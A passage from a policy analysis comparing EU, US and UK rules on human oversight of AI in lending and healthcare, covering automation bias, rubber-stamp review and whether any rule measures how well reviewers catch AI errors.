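Article 14 requires that staff be able to do all of these things, but it doesn't require any particular result. A radiologist who knows about automation bias, understands the software and has an override button could still miss most of its errors without anyone breaking the article. The word "effectively" might support a stricter reading, under which a provider would have to show that people catch the system's mistakes. But the article contains no measure of effectiveness, and the standards that might supply one are late. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a guideline on Article 14, but guidelines can't settle how a court would read it.

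Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act mentions. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, by the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, criticises how the Act divides responsibility for it. The provider must make staff aware of the bias, but the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload and time pressure. For example, a company that sells scan-reading software can show radiologists a warning on the screen but has no control over how many minutes the hospital gives them per scan.

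Awareness may not achieve much, since bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one despite a warning. The best argument for the provision is that it could push providers towards better design, such as showing the source page beside each extracted figure, but it would be better to require such design directly.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera to a database, the Act adds a requirement that doesn't apply to AI used for mammograms or loans. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this for police and border control.

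#### The deployer's side

Article 26 sets duties for deployers, such as a hospital or bank that uses a high-risk system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. They must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, even when staff follow the instructions, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

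This covers much of what Earnest lacked, such as support for its underwriters and proper records. However, Article 26 does not mention incentives, which the Financial Stability Board includes in its test of oversight. If the reports about naviHealth are right, its coordinators could have had the competence and formal authority to depart from a prediction and still have risked discipline for doing so. A regulator could argue that such staff lack real authority or support, but only by reading those terms broadly.

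If EU financial law already regulates a bank's internal governance, the bank fulfils the monitoring duty by complying with those rules. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but whether anyone checks for wrong credit scores depends on how closely banking supervisors apply general governance rules to AI. The bank must still ensure that the people who oversee the AI system are competent.

Some firms already treat Article 26 as a formality. According to the IAPP, teams that must prove they have human oversight often point to an organisational chart. Such a chart shows who is responsible but doesn't show whether they can do the job. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute, complains in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a human is looking at it. Green made the same objection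 to oversight policies in 2021.

The July 2026 law may also narrow Article 14's human oversight requirement for medical devices. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act does. It can then limit the Act's requirements for those products, including Article 14 but not Article 26.

### The softer duty on AI literacy

Article 4 of the AI Act has applied since February 2025 and covers every AI system that an organisation uses, high-risk or not. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the changes to its wording. Organisations used to have to "take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who work with AI. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and need not guarantee any specific level in any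 individual.

The Commission's November 2025 draft would have gone further by replacing the mandatory duty, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. In *EU AI Act* (2026), AI Campus welcomes the duty's survival, but it is a learning platform and benefits when employers have to train people.

In the amending law, the European Parliament and Council justify the softer wording by arguing that a strict duty does not suit every kind of organisation and burdens smaller firms in particular. They add that AI literacy should be a strategic priority whatever the law requires.

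The argument about cost is reasonable, and research on training supports it. Nobody has established what level of AI literacy is "sufficient" for a loan officer to catch wrong scores, and doctors with 20 hours of training still reasoned less accurately when an LLM gave them wrong advice. An inspector enforcing the old wording would probably have ended up checking course certificates. The appeal to strategic priorities is much weaker, because organisations that already treat literacy as a priority don't need the law, and it now allows the others to do very little.

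Critics can also point out that the old wording gave regulators a standard to apply after a failure. If a hospital's staff clearly knew nothing about a system's limits, a regulator could have called their knowledge insufficient. Under the new wording, the hospital could reply that it had offered an online course. In a January 2026 joint opinion on the original proposal, the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the duty on organisations and adding public support.

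The new wording of Article 4 probably reduces protection only slightly, because neither version required anyone to check whether training changed decisions. The postponement of Article 26 matters more, because until December 2027 Article 4 is the only part of the AI Act that concerns the competence of a bank's credit reviewers. It will remain the only one for systems that never count as high-risk.

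Article 4 is also mainly about individuals, because its duty concerns staff and others who operate or use AI. The Act's definition of AI literacy is broad enough to include the knowledge needed for an informed decision to deploy a system, which is partly a matter for boards. Article 26 contains the organisational duties to monitor a system, keep its logs and suspend it.

### When a credit score counts as the decision

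An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent, but even then they can usually ask for human intervention and contest the result. A bank may not avoid the rule just by having an employee sign each decision.

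In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made that harder, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan because of a poor SCHUFA score, and the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

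Without this reading, the applicant might not have been able to hold either company responsible. The bank could say that a person had made the decision and that it didn't know how the score worked. The agency knew how the score worked but could say that it hadn't made any decision.

Under the ruling, a score's practical influence matters more than whether a person signed off on the decision. That test would work well for Cigna's doctors, whose review changed nothing, according to former employees. It is less good at distinguishing careful reviewers from careless ones. If a score is right 98% of the time, reviewers will nearly always follow it whether they check every file properly or check none. The court did not say how often a lender must depart from a score to avoid drawing strongly on it.

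Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". A decision that someone signs off without reviewing therefore still counts as solely automated, but regulators and courts must work out what involvement is meaningful.

### US bank supervisors and generative AI

The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance to US banks on model risk management, SR 11-7, made "effective challenge" a central principle. This meant critical review by people with the incentives, competence and influence to get a model changed. The guidance covered whole models rather than single outputs, so it came close to recommending organisational AI literacy before anyone used the term.

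On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it. The OCC supervises national banks, and the FDIC insures deposits. The new text, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), is Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC and SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve. It still covers testing, validation, monitoring and models bought from vendors, but the regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply.

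The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes software that follows fixed rules not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. The car lender's regression equation would therefore count as a model. An LLM that drafts credit proposals would not be covered, even though figures it misreads could influence the same kind of decision.

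One opinion article in the trade newspaper American Banker argues that the exclusion leaves bankers to sort out many of their concerns about AI for themselves. Another replies, in effect, that the technology is moving too fast for a fixed framework and that banks still have to govern it. The second view is sound, since a bank remains responsible for its lending whatever software it uses, but it doesn't show a risk manager how much checking would be enough.

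The regulators promised to issue a request for information on model risk and AI "in the near future", but they do not appear to have done so as of mid-November. The FDIC did publish a separate request about its examinations of banks' information technology. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the FDIC asks how examiners can tell unsafe adoption of technology from well-controlled experiments.

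#### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin that introduces a framework for its examiners. The US government now uses "super intelligence" to mean what it used to call artificial intelligence, so the framework also covers ordinary chatbots and software agents.

The main principle of the OCC's framework (2026) is that controls could be stronger where a failure would do more harm. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second.

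For uses with serious consequences, OCC examiners can consider whether the people overseeing the AI have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a law firm's summary. Including practical ability is useful because a loan officer with four minutes per file may have enough information and authority but too little time to check anything. The OCC also recognises that testing a system once may not be enough if a vendor's update or a changed prompt can alter its behaviour.

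The framework goes further than most oversight rules on correcting errors. It suggests that after an AI makes a mistake, a bank could identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and have someone independently verify that this work is complete. This would help people who never appeal, a group that includes nearly all patients if the figures in the UnitedHealth lawsuit are right.

The framework does not bind banks. The OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it, and Steptoe stresses that it creates no new supervisory expectations. The OCC used AI to help prepare the document and says that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

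Supervisors can still learn a lot by asking questions. In October, Reuters reported that US regulators were asking banks whether humans remain involved in key decisions, who monitors and approves what AI agents do, and how a bank would shut one down. The report, carried in Khaleej Times as *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), relies on unnamed sources, and the regulators declined to comment. A bank could truthfully say that humans remain involved even if its staff approved everything, but it is harder to answer the questions about monitoring and shutdown by pointing to staff sign-off.

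### International advice and UK accountability

The Financial Stability Board cannot make binding rules, but national authorities often build on its work. Two of its sound practices bear directly on oversight, number 4 on expertise and culture and number 10 on human oversight. A bank needs both, because it can fail at either. For example, its risk managers might know that a model misreads scanned documents while its approvers have no time to check the scans.

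The Board's advice on reviewers comes closer than the AI Act to measuring whether oversight works, because it includes looking for reviewers who approve everything. Its final guidance also asks banks to set approval triggers for agents, so a bank must decide in advance which actions need a person's attention.

The UK has no AI Act, and its financial regulators apply existing rules. These include the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes named executives personally accountable for their part of the business. The regulator can fine or ban an executive who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. This partly answers Green's worry that oversight rules move the blame to the employee at the screen, because the blame can instead move up to the executive who approved the system. However, it is hard to know what counts as reasonable steps when the system is an LLM that the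 firm bought and can't inspect.

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance. It called on the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer-protection rules apply to AI, and on how much senior managers need to know and do about the AI systems they are responsible for. That is close to asking the FCA to define organisational AI literacy for senior managers. In its October findings, which deal with some of the same problems, the FCA told firms to keep human oversight meaningful, but that instruction doesn't give them a method for testing their reviewers.

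In January 2026 the FCA also began the Mills Review, led by Sheldon Mills, one of its senior officials. The review covers how advanced AI could change retail finance over the longer term, including a market in which customers may have their own AI agents. These agents could make it easy to contest every refused loan. Lenders would then learn of many more of their mistakes, but they would also receive many complaints without merit.

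### US healthcare

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device, but Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, so the exemption would not cover the system that looks for bleeds on CT scans.

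In its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support, the FDA described automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. It considered the risk greater when software gives a single answer instead of a list of options, and when a doctor has to act quickly. This was partly why it treated some time-critical software as a medical device. In January 2026 it revised the guidance and became more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

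The FDA's concern about urgency is well founded, because a doctor with no time can't check a recommendation. The evidence on lists is less clear. In the radiology experiment on formats of LLM advice, a list helped doctors less than a plain answer did, while explained reasoning helped them find errors. This last result supports the condition that doctors be able to review the basis for a recommendation. But being able to review it doesn't ensure that they catch errors. Radiologists in the mammography experiments could see the whole image and still accepted many wrong suggestions.

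In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group. The guidance recommends that hospitals set up governance for AI, train staff for their roles, assess risks and bias, monitor quality after launch and report safety events confidentially. This is close to what Stanford and Duke do. The guidance is voluntary, but the Joint Commission has influence because many hospitals depend on its accreditation for Medicare payments. If it made local testing an accreditation standard, the independent hospitals that now test least would have a strong reason to start, but would need help to pay for it.

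#### California's rule on insurance denials

California has gone further on health insurance with SB 1120, a state law in force since January 2025. It bars AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or other health professional who is competent in the clinical issues must decide medical necessity, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The tool may not base its output solely on data about groups of patients, and the insurer must periodically review the tool's performance and results.

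The law therefore requires competence and individual attention as well as a signature. A doctor who signed 50 denials in ten seconds without opening a file would break it. A plaintiff would find it easier to prove that a doctor never looked at a file than that the decision was medically wrong.

It would do less for a patient like Nick van Terheyden, because a second Cigna doctor looked at his records and still upheld the wrong denial. A rule about who decides also doesn't change an insurer's interest in denying coverage. The law doesn't cover everyone, because federal law largely keeps states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves and Medicare Advantage plans, including the UnitedHealth plans in the nH Predict lawsuit.

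### Why so few rules require results

| Rule or guidance | Must a person take part? | Must that person be competent? | Must anyone measure whether the checks work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | A person must be able to intervene | The design must help staff understand the system | Oversight must be effective, but without a set measure |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Yes | Yes | Deployers monitor the system, not expressly the reviewers |
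| AI Act, Article 4 | No | Employers support literacy, without a set level | No |
| GDPR after SCHUFA | Yes, unless an exception applies | Not expressly | No |
| US model-risk guidance | No | For those who manage models | It recommends testing models, not reviewers |
| OCC framework | Examiners may consider it | Examiners may consider it | Testing is among the considerations |
| Financial Stability Board | Depends on the risk | Yes, as advice | It advises watching for reviewers who approve everything |
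| FDA exemption | A professional must be able to review the basis | Congress assumes it | No |
| Joint Commission | Depends on the use | Training, as advice | It advises monitoring the AI |
| California, SB 1120 | Yes | Yes | Insurers review the tool, not expressly the clinicians |

Regulators have good reasons not to require what the last column describes. The share of errors that reviewers detect depends on how hard the errors are to spot, so a required rate of 80% would be too easy for some systems and impossible for others. An organisation could also pass by planting obvious errors. A small hospital may see too few cases to measure the rate precisely.

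These are good objections to a pass mark, but they are weaker against a duty to measure. The US Mammography Quality Standards Act already imposes such a duty. Clinics must follow up the mammograms their radiologists call positive, compare those readings with biopsy results, and analyse the results at least once a year, for each radiologist and for the clinic as a whole. The rules set no minimum score, so a clinic gains nothing by choosing easy cases.

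The method starts from positive readings, so a clinic learns that it missed a cancer only if it later hears of the diagnosis, and it must then review the earlier images. Similarly, a lender that audited only the cases where its reviewers overrode the AI would miss the AI errors they accepted. To find those, it would also have to recheck a random sample of the files on which they agreed with the AI.
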